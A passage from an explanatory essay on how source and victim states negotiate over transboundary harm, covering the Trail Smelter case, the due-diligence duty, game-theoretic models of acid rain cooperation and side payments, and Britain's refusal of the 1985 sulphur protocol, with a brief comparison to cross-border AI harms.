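# Source states and victim states in negotiations over transboundary harm, from acid rain and rivers to AI

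## What makes a state a source or a victim, and what does international law already require?

Transboundary harm is damage that an activity in one country causes in another. Negotiating over it is awkward because the country that could prevent the damage has to pay to do so, while its neighbour gets most of the benefit. Lawyers usually start from the Trail Smelter dispute, in which sulphur fumes from a Canadian lead and zinc smelter damaged crops and trees in the US state of Washington during the 1920s and 1930s.

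The smelter stood in a gorge of the Columbia River at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the border, and the surface wind generally blew down the valley toward the United States. According to UNRIAA's *Trail smelter case (United States, Canada)* (1952), the United Nations' published text of the awards, the plant emitted about 4,700 tons of sulphur a month in 1924 and about 10,000 in 1930. A farmer named J. H. Stroh made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that its fumes had done damage, and paid some farmers, until residents formed an association in August 1928 whose members could not settle without its board's consent. By then the US government had taken the matter up with Canada. A joint commission of the two countries put all damage up to the start of 1932 at $350,000, but its reports were not binding, and in 1933 the US government complained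 that the damage was continuing. The two governments did not sign a convention until April 1935, when Canada agreed to pay the $350,000 and to let a tribunal of three settle the rest.

In 1938 the tribunal awarded the United States a further $78,000 for damage between January 1932 and October 1937. The United States had asked for about $2.1 million, including interest. Much of the gap arose because the damage was hard to prove. Fire, logging and an older American smelter had also thinned the forests, and neither government had surveyed the timber at the start of 1932. The tribunal rejected the claims for livestock and town property for lack of evidence, and it thought the claim for lost business too remote. In 1941 it set hourly limits on the smelter's future sulphur emissions, which varied with the season, the wind and the turbulence of the air. In the growing season, the smelter had to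 cut its emissions by four tons of sulphur an hour if the wind was unfavourable and a recorder between the smelter and the border showed 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for two successive twenty-minute periods. If the air was also too still, it had to stop emitting sulphur altogether.

Canada was the source state in this dispute, the state where the cross-border harm originated, and the United States was the victim state, where the harm occurred. Economists call harm that flows mainly in one direction a unidirectional externality. Smoke moved down the valley from Canada to farms in Washington, so the United States could not respond by causing similar harm in Canada.

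Harm is shared when each state both pollutes and suffers. Each can then retaliate with its own pollution, or hold back its own cuts until the other side makes some, but each also loses some standing to complain. The Trail tribunal discussed an older American case in which Missouri asked the US Supreme Court to stop Illinois from sending sewage down the rivers. The Court refused after finding, among other things, that Missouri did the same. Climate change is the largest case of shared harm. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) describes it as a risk that affects all states and to which all contribute, though in very different degrees.

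A state is a source or a victim only with respect to a particular harm, and the source of one harm can be the victim of the next. The Trail tribunal, ruling on smoke that blew from Canada into the United States, remarked that Canadian interests might one day have a complaint against an American company, and that both countries therefore had an equal interest in fair compensation and in the rejection of unproven claims. That prospect probably made arbitration easier for Canada to accept than it would be for a state that never expects to suffer harm from across a border.

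### The no-harm rule

The Trail Smelter tribunal held in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, so as to cause injury by fumes in another state. The rule applies only if the case is "of serious consequence" and the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. The tribunal found little international precedent and relied heavily on US Supreme Court decisions in suits between American states, as the 1935 convention allowed. States and courts have nevertheless built on the award ever since, and the International Court of Justice traces the duty to prevent transboundary environmental harm to it.

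The best-known statement of the duty to prevent transboundary harm is Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1972. Under it, states have a sovereign right to exploit their own resources under their own environmental policies, and a responsibility to ensure that activities within their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states or of areas beyond any state's jurisdiction. Both sides in a dispute can therefore cite the principle, the source state for its right and the victim state for the source's responsibility. The declaration was not a treaty, but the responsibility now binds states as customary international law, meaning rules that hold because states generally follow them and accept them as law. The International Court of Justice recognized it as part of international law in 1996.

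The International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) sets out the rules in detail, in draft articles with commentary by the UN's expert body for codifying international law. The commission calls a source state the "State of origin". Under article 3, that state must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant transboundary harm, or at least to minimize the risk of it. These risks range from a high probability of significant harm to a low probability of disaster. The state must require prior authorization for activities that carry such risks, including those already under way, and must base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. States likely to be affected have a right to be consulted, but they cannot veto the project.

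The commission also limited its articles to harm that arises through the "physical consequences" of an activity, which excludes damage from another state's monetary or social policy. Those consequences must follow from the nature of the activity, without a policy decision in between. Stockpiling weapons is covered because the stockpile may explode by accident, not because a government may decide to fire the weapons.

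The obligation throughout is one of due diligence, a standard of conduct, so a state that has made the required effort has complied even if the harm happens anyway. The required effort is considerable. According to the commission, the source state needs adequate laws, an administration able to monitor the activity, and enforcement. It must also keep up with changes in technology and science, and take more care when the hazard is greater. Weak domestic law is no excuse. In the nineteenth-century *Alabama* arbitration, Britain defined due diligence as the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic concerns, and the tribunal objected that this overlooked a state's duty to amend inadequate laws. Governments have occasionally conceded the point, as Switzerland did after pollution from the Sandoz company reached the Rhine in 1986, when its government acknowledged that it had not regulated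 its pharmaceutical industry with due diligence.

The standard leaves open nearly everything a negotiator would want to settle. "Significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be serious, and the commission conceded that what counts as significant depends on the circumstances and the period. The care a state owes varies with its wealth, its administrative capacity and the cost of the technology. These criteria are not unreasonable, but they mean that a source state can seldom know in advance that it has done enough, nor can a victim state often prove that it has not.

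Argentina won on procedure but lost on pollution when it challenged Uruguay's authorization of pulp mills on the river the two countries share. Uruguay had authorized the mills over Argentina's strenuous objections. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations by issuing the first environmental authorizations before informing the two countries' river commission. On the pollution claim, the Court found "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had failed to act with due diligence, as Cariboni (2010) reported in *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River*. Payne (2010), in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, noted that the larger mill had been producing pulp for more than two years by the time of the judgment, but emphasized a gain for future victims, the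 Court's recognition that international law requires an environmental impact assessment.

It therefore seems easier for a victim state to win a claim that the source state failed to inform it than a claim that the source state did too little to prevent the harm. Whether failing to inform is itself a lack of due diligence remains unsettled. *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, from the European Society of International Law, treats a procedural lapse as a possible lack of due diligence in some circumstances and a separate breach in others, and finds the Court's decisions unclear on how the two are related.

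In its climate opinion of July 2025, the Court held that the duty extends to the climate system, rejecting the argument of some participating states and organizations that it covers only direct cross-border harm of the Trail Smelter kind. It also held that the standard of due diligence for the climate system is "stringent" and that states must regulate private operators as well as public ones. The opinion was unanimous, which the American Society of International Law counted as only the fifth time in the Court's nearly eighty years of advisory opinions. But the customary duty does not specify how many tons each state must cut. The Court took the 1.5°C limit on warming from a treaty, the Paris Agreement.

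### Why victims still want treaties

Even in Trail Smelter, where a tribunal set hourly numerical limits without a treaty on emissions, it could do so only because both governments had given it the power. The tribunal described its powers as "derived from and limited by" the 1935 convention, and it would not have existed without Canada's signature. Compensation for any damage that recurred after October 1940 also depended on Canada's consent, because it was due only if the two governments first agreed on how to handle the claims. The United States had proposed a more automatic scheme, with a fixed payment whenever the recorded concentration of gas passed a certain level for a certain time, but the tribunal refused because it thought this would unduly hamper the smelter.

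A treaty can supply what the general duty lacks, above all a numerical limit and a deadline. But it binds only the states that accept it, a principle governments included in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Downwind countries therefore cannot impose a limit on an upwind country that has not accepted it, however many of them agree. Even general principles that most lawyers regard as sound may never become a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023) recalled in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly "took note" of the 2001 articles. The International Law Commission's status page, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in July 2015, lists "None" under treaties concluded from the draft.

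A victim state cannot always take the source state to court, because the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between two states only if both have consented. They can consent in advance, through a treaty clause or a general declaration, or for the particular case. Argentina could bring Uruguay to court because a 1975 treaty on the river gave the Court jurisdiction over disputes about that treaty. Without such advance consent, a victim needs the source state's agreement to sue it. The General Assembly can request an advisory opinion without any state's consent, as it did in the climate case, but Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) describes that opinion as authoritative guidance that is "not binding".

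A state that refuses a treaty is still bound by the customary duty. The Court held this for the climate treaties in its climate opinion, and it placed the burden on the outside state to show that its policies meet its customary obligations. But under the United Nations text, an outsider that cooperates with the treaty parties in an equivalent way may be considered to have met those obligations. The opinion gives a victim state an argument, but it is much less useful as a remedy when no court has jurisdiction over the outsider.

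### Four ways to resist a rule

Since so much turns on the source state's consent, it matters how a state withholds it. There are four ways to resist a rule that other states want:

- **Preventing adoption.** The state keeps negotiators from agreeing on any text. Where they work by consensus a single determined objection is enough; where a majority can adopt the text, the objector needs allies.
- **Weakening the text.** The state lets an agreement through once a limit has become an aspiration, or once an exemption covers the industry that causes the harm.
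- **Staying out.** Other states adopt the rule and the source state declines to join, as Britain did with the 1985 sulphur protocol.
- **Joining without complying.** The state accepts the obligation and then does not carry it out.

If Canada and the United States alone had tried to negotiate a limit on smelter smoke in 1930, Canada's refusal to join would have prevented adoption, because a treaty needs at least two parties. If one of thirty countries refuses, the other twenty-nine can still adopt a treaty, but their benefit depends on how much of the smoke comes from the country that refused. If that country produces most of it, the treaty will do little to clean the air.

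Weakening is the hardest of the four to detect afterwards. The source state may join the treaty and comply perfectly with a text that requires almost nothing, so the weakening shows only when the final text is compared with what the victims first proposed, not in the number of signatures or the compliance record. Joining without complying is the only one of the four that breaks the treaty itself. It gives the victim a legal claim that it would not otherwise have, although the victim must still find a court with jurisdiction. Anyone who asks whether a state "blocked" a rule therefore has to check for all four, since a state that never cast a veto may have weakened the rule during drafting.

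The question has arisen for artificial intelligence. Developers in a few countries, above all the United States and China, build the most capable systems. Most other countries use systems whose makers they cannot regulate directly, and some incidents have already crossed borders. If the harm turns out to run mostly from the countries that host AI developers to the countries that import AI, the importers will need the hosts' consent, much as the farmers below Trail needed Canada's.

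## What decides whether a state pushes for rules or resists them?

A government that has to consent to a limit on its own emissions will usually ask what the limit would cost and how much of the damage falls on its own people. The political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta built a theory on those two quantities in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (1994). They called the damage that a country suffers its ecological vulnerability. Abatement cost is what the country gives up to reduce the harm, in money, output or delay. Rating each country high or low on both gives four negotiating roles:

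| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low abatement cost** | Bystander | Pusher |
| **High abatement cost** | Dragger | Intermediate |

Pushers suffer badly from pollution and can cut it cheaply, so they demand strict rules, while draggers resist such rules because they suffer little and would have to pay a lot. Intermediates want the damage to stop but would also have to pay a lot, and bystanders have little reason to ask for a rule or to fight one. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta expected these last two groups to favour rules somewhere between those that pushers and draggers want.

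If harm runs entirely one way, the grid becomes simpler. The source state suffers none of the damage, so its abatement cost alone decides whether it is a bystander or a dragger. The victim state emits little or nothing of what it wants to stop, so a rule costs it almost nothing and it can demand a great deal.

Countries can change roles. In *National Self-interest*, a later encyclopedia article, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002) pointed out that new technology often lowers abatement costs, which lets former draggers and intermediates accept stricter rules. They also extended the theory from negotiation to compliance. It predicts that a dragger that signs a treaty anyway will comply poorly or not at all, while a pusher will comply fully and has some reason to make the cuts even if it never signs. A victim state that persuades a dragger to sign may therefore get a treaty partner that doesn't comply.

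### How the predictions fared

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta tested the grid on the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which covers chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, and the 1985 sulphur protocol, whose parties agreed to cut their emissions by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. For ozone they used data on skin cancer, since a thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet radiation that causes it. They relied on what governments knew in the early 1980s, because it became clear only after the Montreal Protocol that the thinning was worst near the poles. For acid rain they used maps of critical loads, the amounts of acid that ecosystems can absorb without lasting damage. They took the cost curves for cutting sulphur from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria. To compare countries of different size, they expressed abatement cost as a share of national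 income.

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta knew these measures were rough. Skin cancer has other causes, and they had too few countries to separate those causes statistically. The critical-load maps dated from 1991, six years after the sulphur protocol. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta defended using the maps by arguing that earlier emission cuts had helped the ecosystems too little to change any country's incentives.

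The predictions largely held for ozone. For acid rain, only the pushers behaved as expected, and countries in the other three groups mostly did little about sulphur in the 1980s and early 1990s. This is a serious failure for anyone interested in source states, because the theory identified the countries that would demand a rule but did not distinguish draggers from bystanders. It also does less well on climate change. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta reported a 1995 study in which Rowlands scored 24 countries on their exposure to sea-level rise and crop damage and on their abatement costs, then predicted whether each would promote an agreement, resist it or stay passive. He was right about 11 of them, compared with about eight expected from random guessing.

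Some critics thought that abatement cost alone would explain as much. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta replied that a country with no vulnerability would have no reason to accept a costly remedy, which seems right. They did concede that the line between high and low is relative to the countries in the sample, so it is nearly arbitrary if those countries differ little.

### What a cut is worth to each side

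The grid sorts countries, but it doesn't show how far apart the positions of a source and a victim are, or whether any bargain would suit both. A small example can show this. Suppose a source state can cut its pollution by *a* units at a total cost of *a*² million, so one unit costs 1 million, two cost 4 million and five cost 25 million. Each unit cut prevents 10 million in damage, 2 million at home and 8 million in the victim state.

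Acting alone, the source state counts only the damage at home. Its net benefit is 2*a* − *a*², which is greatest at *a* = 1. A second unit would cost it another 3 million and save it only 2 million. If it counted the damage in both countries, the net benefit would be 10*a* − *a*², which is greatest at *a* = 5.

Cutting 5 units instead of 1 raises the source's cost from 1 million to 25 million, an increase of 24 million. The four extra units save it 8 million at home, so its net loss is 16 million. The victim gains 8 million from each extra unit, or 32 million in total. Together the two countries are 16 million better off, but the source will refuse unless someone makes up its loss. Economists call this compensation a side payment, which is money or another benefit that the victim gives the source in return for reducing the harm. Any payment between 16 million and 32 million leaves both countries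 better off. Without a side payment, the source has no reason to accept a limit that requires more than the one unit it would cut anyway.

Now suppose that, of the 10 million in damage per unit, 6 million falls at home and 4 million abroad. Acting alone, the source state cuts 3 units. The joint optimum is still 5 because the total damage per unit has not changed. Moving from 3 to 5 costs the source state another 16 million and saves it 12 million at home, a net loss of 4 million, while the victim state gains 8 million.

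| Damage per unit at home / abroad | Source cuts alone | Joint optimum | Source's net loss from moving | Victim's gain | Payment that suits both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 8 million | 1 unit | 5 units | 16 million | 32 million | 16 to 32 million |
| 6 / 4 million | 3 units | 5 units | 4 million | 8 million | 4 to 8 million |

Halving the share of the damage that falls abroad, from 80 to 40 per cent, reduced the source's loss by three quarters, because with these cost and damage figures the loss varies with the square of that share. A source state that discovers it is also harming itself will therefore do more without being asked and need much less persuading to do the rest. Something like this happened in the early 1980s, when West Germans learned how badly acid rain had damaged their own forests.

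Theorists usually assume that every country is vulnerable to the pollution, according to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), which models treaties among countries that are vulnerable and countries that are not. In that model, total emissions fall as more of a treaty's members are vulnerable. This fits the example, since only a country that suffers has its own reason to cut. In *Optimal Control of Acid Rain in Japan and China*, Nagase and Silva (2001) similarly thought that economists had neglected the one-way case of sulphur blowing from China to Japan.

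### The acid rain game

The economist Karl-Göran Mäler made the same calculation for 26 European countries in "The acid rain game" (1989). He took each country's cost curve from IIASA and used a matrix that meteorologists in Norway compile for a European monitoring programme. The matrix shows what share of each country's sulphur lands in each of the others and, on the diagonal, what share lands at home. For Britain the home share was about a third. *Optimal Acid Rain Abatement Policy for Europe* (Halkos and Hutton, 1994) cites an estimate that British power plants and industrial boilers emitted 1,436 thousand tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 1990, of which 477 thousand tonnes fell on Britain. The rest fell on neighbouring countries or the sea, or could not be traced.

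Nobody had reliably measured the damage in money, so Mäler inferred it from what governments had already done. He assumed that each government had cut its emissions until cutting another tonne would cost as much as the damage it prevented at home. Suppose a country stopped when the next tonne would have cost $300 to cut, and a third of its sulphur lands on its own territory. Cutting one tonne spares it a third of a tonne, so it must value the damage from a full tonne at $900. Mäler repeated this for every country, treated the damage from each further tonne as constant, and looked for the set of cuts that would minimize Europe's combined cost of abatement and damage.

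Halkos and Hutton report that Mäler estimated Europe's total gain from full cooperation at 6,248 million Deutschmarks, or roughly $2,000 million. Emissions would have fallen by an average of 39 per cent, and 11 of the 26 countries would have had to cut as much as was technically feasible. But Mäler also found that some countries, mainly net exporters of emissions, would lose from cooperation and would have to be compensated, as Andersson (1990) reported in *Government Failure*.

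Halkos and Hutton, economists at the University of York, redid the exercise for 27 countries and the year 2000. They assumed that damage rises more than in proportion to acid deposition, because ecosystems pass one threshold of tolerance after another. The total gain was only about $45 million, of which West Germany received $37 million. Ten countries lost. Belgium lost most, at $9.4 million, and the Soviet Union, Britain and Czechoslovakia each lost between $2.5 million and $2.9 million. Britain's loss was about $2.6 million in the country-by-country results, although a separate comparison with West Germany implies about $1.6 million. They explained that Britain gained little from other countries' cuts and that its own were relatively expensive. Even the larger loss was only about 2 per cent of Britain's combined abatement and damage costs, so on these estimates a modest payment would have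 covered it.

They also calculated what Europe could achieve without payments if no country could end up worse off than before. The financial gain fell by about a third, and the extra sulphur removed fell by more than half, from 1,708 thousand tonnes to 715 thousand. Some gain remained because most European countries both send and receive sulphur, so they can exchange cuts. Under the same restriction, there would be nothing to agree on in the worked example, where only one country pollutes.

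Mäler's estimate of the gain was more than forty times Halkos and Hutton's, although the tonnages were of the same order, about 4.5 million tonnes of sulphur against 3.146 million. Halkos and Hutton attributed the difference partly to their emission forecasts and pollution data, but most of it seems to come from the monetary value placed on damage. They noted that another economist, David Newbery, had estimated damage by a different method and reached figures similar to Mäler's. The size of the gain is therefore very uncertain. It is more certain that some net exporters would lose, though both studies reached this result by inferring damage from past policy.

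That inference is the weakest step. A government may have done little about sulphur because it did not know about the damage, or because its power companies opposed controls, but under this method its country would still be counted as not minding acid rain. In 1990 West Germany had a sulphur abatement rate of 42 per cent and East Germany one of 1 per cent, which implied that West Germans strongly disliked acid rain and East Germans hardly minded it. Forest damage suggests the reverse. Albin (1993), in *Negotiating the Acid Rain Problem in Europe*, cited findings from 1985 that acid deposition had damaged about 86 per cent of East German woodland, against just over half of West German forests. When Halkos and Hutton applied the West German valuation to East Germany, to allow for reunification, they predicted that it would have an abatement rate of 34 per cent without any cooperation. The same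 problem affects Britain, whose abatement rate in 1990 was also 1 per cent. To conclude from this that Britain would lose by cooperating comes close to assuming that its government had been right to do so little.

In a later paper, *The Acid Rain Differential Game*, Mäler and de Zeeuw (1998) instead modelled damage through the soil, which gradually loses its capacity to neutralize acid when sulphur exceeds the critical load. Critical loads at least depend on the soil rather than on a government's past choices. They applied the model to Great Britain and Ireland.

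### Threats and rewards

The worked example shows that a payment can get a source state to agree, but the victim might also use threats. A victim that could credibly threaten the source with a loss of more than 16 million would not need to pay anything. Mitchell and Keilbach (2001) argued in *Situation Structure and Institutional Design* that the balance of power between the two states decides which method the victim uses.

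According to Mitchell and Keilbach, states that harm each other tend to negotiate only over that harm and enforce the agreement by reciprocity, each keeping to its limits as long as the others do. A victim of one-way harm cannot respond in kind, so it has to use what political scientists call issue linkage, which means tying agreement on one subject to concessions or penalties on another. Victims stronger than the source tend to use sanctions or coercion, while weaker victims offer rewards.

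Mitchell and Keilbach illustrated the argument with whaling, the ozone layer and pollution of the Rhine. The United States could threaten whaling nations with sanctions, whereas the downstream states on the Rhine helped pay for France to hold back its salt. On ozone, they quoted the American negotiator Richard Benedick's view that trade restrictions would not have deterred China and India, whose potential home markets were huge. The treaty's parties set up a fund for developing countries instead. In this theory, a victim's strength depends on its power over the source on the issue at hand, so a rich country may still be a weak victim if the source can do without its trade.

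Mitchell and Keilbach stated most of the theory's limits themselves. They set out to explain how states design an agreement, not whether they will make one or whether it will work. In the Rhine case, they acknowledged the political scientist Thomas Bernauer's argument that the agreement had only a small effect on what France did. Albin doubted that coercion achieves much in this field, because a few heavy polluters can make a treaty ineffective by staying out, even if they are otherwise weak. Finland's conduct fits the prediction about weak victims better. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta noted that it was willing to pay to reduce pollution in the neighbouring regions of Russia.

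### Who should pay?

Many people think it is unjust to pay a polluter to stop, as happens under "victim pays", where the victim compensates the source for the cost of cutting pollution. Under the "polluter pays" principle, the source bears the cost of prevention, and stronger versions also require the source to compensate the victim for any remaining damage. Canada did roughly this in the Trail Smelter case.

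Both rules can produce the same cut. If the source in the first example had to pay the victim 8 million for every unit it failed to cut, it would take into account the full 10 million of damage from each unit and choose to cut 5. The rules differ in who ends up poorer. Under polluter pays, the source bears the 16 million loss and also owes compensation for any remaining pollution, whereas under victim pays it may gain.

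Governments endorsed the polluter-pays principle in 1972 through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But Andersson observed that it had rarely led one country to compensate another, except in obvious cases of polluted water. More often, he wrote, the victim state had made military or trade concessions to prevent pollution in the other country. This is largely because the source state has to consent to any rule, and it has little reason to accept one under which it pays for everything.

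The legal objection to victim-pays arrangements is that the victim may be paying the source to do what due diligence already requires. The objection is strong in principle, but a lack of diligence is hard to prove, as Argentina found with the Uruguayan pulp mills.

Payment may also invite more pollution, or at least more threats of it. Andersson warned that a country which expects assistance may pretend to care less about its environment than it does. In the first example, a source that feigned complete indifference would claim that it would cut nothing without a deal and that cutting five units would cost it 25 million. The victim would then think it had to offer at least 25 million, when 16 million would have been enough. It would also be willing to pay up to 40 million instead of 32 million, because it would expect no cut without a deal.

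Andersson also showed that the possibility of payment can prevent a treaty. In one of his games, two countries pollute each other, and one of them suffers more from the pollution. If payments are possible, the country that suffers less refuses a binding agreement, waits for its neighbour to clean up, and is then paid to do the same. Its welfare is then 0.8, compared with 0.2 under the agreement. If payments are impossible, it accepts the agreement, because otherwise neither country cleans up and it gets nothing. This result depends on the harm being shared, because the source of a one-way harm gains nothing from the victim's efforts, and a ban on payments would give it no reason to sign.

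Bergman, Cesar and Klaassen (1990), in *A Scheme for Sharing the Costs of Reducing Sulfur Emissions in Europe*, reported that Sweden and the Netherlands were discussing whether to pay for cuts abroad instead of making more expensive ones at home, and that Dutch electricity producers had suggested investing in Poland. They proposed a European fund. Each country would report its abatement costs and choose a target for the sulphur falling on its territory. The fund would find the cheapest set of cuts that met all the targets, reimburse the countries that made them, and charge each member a fixed fraction of what it would have paid to reach its target alone. In their example the fraction was about 36 per cent, so every country that would otherwise have had to pay saved nearly two thirds.

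The scheme gave source states a reason to exaggerate their costs, although a country that did so would also raise its own contribution and might lose the work to a cheaper neighbour. Ten victim states, including Sweden, Norway and the Netherlands, could also gain by understating how much protection they wanted, because cuts made for their neighbours would protect them anyway. Bergman and colleagues thought that cooperation might be worthwhile despite some deceit, and that the fund could check both costs and targets. Andersson also thought the problem manageable, since a victim can make its payment conditional on the source investing its own money too. These safeguards seem adequate when a state inflates the cost of a scrubber at a known power station, but they would work less well where outsiders cannot observe what the source would have done without payment.

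### What else moves governments

The discussion so far has treated the state as a single decision-maker, but even within one country, the people who pay for a cut are seldom the ones who benefit from it. Andersson argued that governments tend to undervalue the environment because they respond to political pressure, and future generations exert none. If the source government in the first example gave damage to its own citizens only half its proper weight, it would cut half a unit instead of one, and would resist a treaty that required only the one-unit cut that best serves its own people.

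Domestic pressure can also favour regulation. *Why Countries Support International Environmental Agreements* (Sprinz, 1992) combined opinion surveys, expert interviews and pollution data to study support for Europe's acid rain agreements. It considered public concern and the opposing interests of polluting industries and firms that sell abatement equipment, and found support for both domestic and pollution-based explanations. In the two cases Sprinz studied with Vaahtoranta, countries that hoped to sell such equipment favoured stricter rules. A government can therefore push for rules because its industry would benefit, regardless of how much pollution damages its own environment.

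Scientific uncertainty affects both variables in the grid, since governments act on what they believe about the damage and the costs. Sweden drove the acid rain negotiations of the 1970s after showing that most of the sulphur acidifying its lakes came from abroad. A source state may doubt such evidence sincerely or because doubt is convenient. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta recalled that the United States cited both scientific uncertainty and high abatement costs on climate change, and it is hard to tell from the outside how much each mattered.

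They also discussed the researcher Kawashima's interviews about the carbon dioxide policies of five industrialized countries, which broadly supported the grid. Americans stressed the cost of cuts, while people in Britain, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands worried about the damage. But Japan's wish for an active international role also shaped its policy, and pressure within the European Union also shaped Britain's. In Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, individual leaders pushed for cuts regardless of the cost or the evidence of harm.

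Fairness is harder to separate from interest because, as Albin admitted, negotiators also use it as a tactic. Her best evidence for the role of fairness is the 1985 sulphur protocol, which required equal percentage cuts. Such cuts are wasteful because they ignore differences in cost and in where the sulphur falls. Halkos and Hutton cited calculations that Europe could have cut its total emissions by 40 per cent for the price of the 30 per cent formula by cutting where it was cheapest. Yet 21 states signed the protocol, among them West Germany, France, Italy and the Soviet Union, which had earlier vetoed specific limits. In Albin's account, the formula succeeded because it was simple and looked impartial, and because a group of countries had already adopted it unilaterally in 1984, which gave the others a standard to meet.

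The United States and Britain asked for an earlier base year, so that the reductions they had made before 1980 would count. Most other participants rejected this as unfair. They also had a practical reason to refuse, since an earlier base year would have required few or no further cuts from the two countries.

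## Why did Britain refuse the 1985 sulphur protocol?

In July 1985, 21 states agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. Britain, which emitted more sulphur dioxide than any other country in western Europe, refused to join them. Ministers said the science was unsettled, the base year was unfair, cuts might not restore acid lakes, and a fixed commitment was unnecessary. Sweden and Norway had by then spent almost eighteen years gathering scientific evidence, because they could do little about their own acid lakes without other countries' help.

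### How Scandinavia traced the sulphur

The Swedish soil scientist Svante Odén made acid rain a public issue on 24 October 1967 with an article in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*. He used measurements from a network of stations that had collected and analysed rain across Europe since 1954. They showed that rain over Scandinavia was becoming more acid, and Odén blamed sulphur from Britain and central Europe. Norway's salmon catches had been falling for decades, and in 1927 the Norwegian professor Knut Dahl had suggested that acid water might be one of the causes.

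According to IVL Swedish Environmental Research Institute's *Acid Rain* (2018), the record of a symposium where scientists and officials looked back on these events, Sweden raised the matter at the OECD within weeks and got no response. A Swedish delegate, Göran Persson, then took it to the OECD's air pollution committee, whose members mostly thought that sulphur dioxide was a local problem and that tall chimneys would solve it. He was close to losing the argument when he reminded them that radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests had travelled between continents, and the committee then agreed to investigate.

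Nordic scientists designed the project, and eleven west European countries took part. They listed their emissions, measured sulphur in air and rain, and used weather models to estimate where each country's sulphur came down. In 1977 the OECD published the main conclusion that emissions from other countries measurably affected the air in every European country. Modellers set out the results in tables of senders and receivers, which became known as blame matrices. Mäler's acid rain game used a later table of this kind.

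*Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe*, a 1983 survey by the American lawyers Wetstone and Rosencranz, put the foreign share of Sweden's acid deposition at 70 to 80 per cent. More than 60 per cent of the sulphur that fell on Norway came from abroad. Britain was the largest foreign contributor to both countries, and it contributed more to Norway's acid deposition than Norway did. In Sweden, eight other foreign countries also contributed substantially.

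Norway emitted about 145,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, while Britain emitted 4.7 million. Norway's environment ministry estimated that cutting the country's emissions by a quarter would raise the pH of its rain by a negligible 0.02 at most. The thin soils and granite of southern Norway could neutralize little acid, and more than half the lakes in the four southernmost counties had lost their fish.

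### From Geneva to Helsinki

The first treaty on the problem owed much to the Cold War. The Soviet Union proposed air pollution as a subject on which East and West could cooperate. Western governments were sceptical, but Gro Harlem Brundtland, then Norway's environment minister, went to Moscow and helped bring the two sides together. They signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in Geneva in November 1979, under the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which included both blocs and North America.

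The Nordic countries wanted the convention to require a percentage cut in sulphur dioxide, or at least a standstill. Britain and West Germany led the opposition and refused both. The Nordic countries settled for joint research and monitoring, information exchange, and a duty to consult neighbours about policy changes that would significantly affect cross-border sulphur. Britain and West Germany had thus weakened the text, which is one of the four ways to resist a rule. Wetstone and Rosencranz explained that Britain reluctantly supported the convention because it expected new nuclear power stations to reduce its sulphur emissions anyway, so it could comply without changing any policy.

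West Germany changed sides after discovering the damage to its own forests. In June 1983 Norway, Sweden and Finland proposed that every member of the convention should cut its sulphur dioxide emissions to 30 per cent below 1980 levels by 1993. Most of the others responded coolly, but Norway promised to make the cut anyway. Countries that made the same promise became known as the 30% Club. The club had twelve members by May 1984, according to *Presentation on Acid Deposition* (Nicholson, 1984), a private briefing for Margaret Thatcher by her chief scientific adviser. It had eighteen by October, according to the acid rain newsletter AirClim (1984).

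The club's promise became a treaty in Helsinki on 8 July 1985. The United Nations' *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on long-range transboundary air pollution* (1987) committed each party to reducing its annual sulphur emissions "or their transboundary fluxes" by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. A country could therefore comply by reducing only the sulphur that crossed its borders. Parties had to report their emissions every year, but the protocol set no penalty for missing the target and left disputes to negotiation.

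Hansard (1985), the official record of the British Parliament, lists the 21 signatories. They were the following:

- **Nordic countries:** Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden.
- **Other western Europe:** Austria, Belgium, France, Italy, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Switzerland and West Germany.
- **Eastern bloc:** Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and the Soviet Union, with its Byelorussian and Ukrainian republics signing separately.
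- **North America:** Canada.

Besides Britain, the countries that stayed out included the United States, Poland, Spain and Ireland.

### Was the science unsettled?

In a written answer on 22 May 1984, Thatcher told Parliament that the relationship between power station emissions and the damage blamed on acid rain was "uncertain" (Hansard, 1984). Nicholson's briefing, which reached her three days later, was more specific. He expected her to conclude that the acidification of lakes and streams was "fairly well understood" and that the long-term solution was to reduce sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from power stations and vehicles. He thought the death of forests was complex and poorly understood, with vehicles the most likely major cause, and he warned against expensive measures taken in a panic.

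Thatcher's answer was therefore fair about German forests but misleading about Scandinavian lakes, the main Nordic complaint. William Waldegrave, the junior environment minister, came close to admitting this in January 1985, in the Commons debate that gives the fullest statement of the government's position. He said that Britain had a case to answer on the acid waters of southern Scandinavia (Hansard, *Commons Chamber*, 1985). Yet in March, when asked for a list of known damage, he replied that such damage "cannot readily be distinguished from other forms" (Hansard, 1985).

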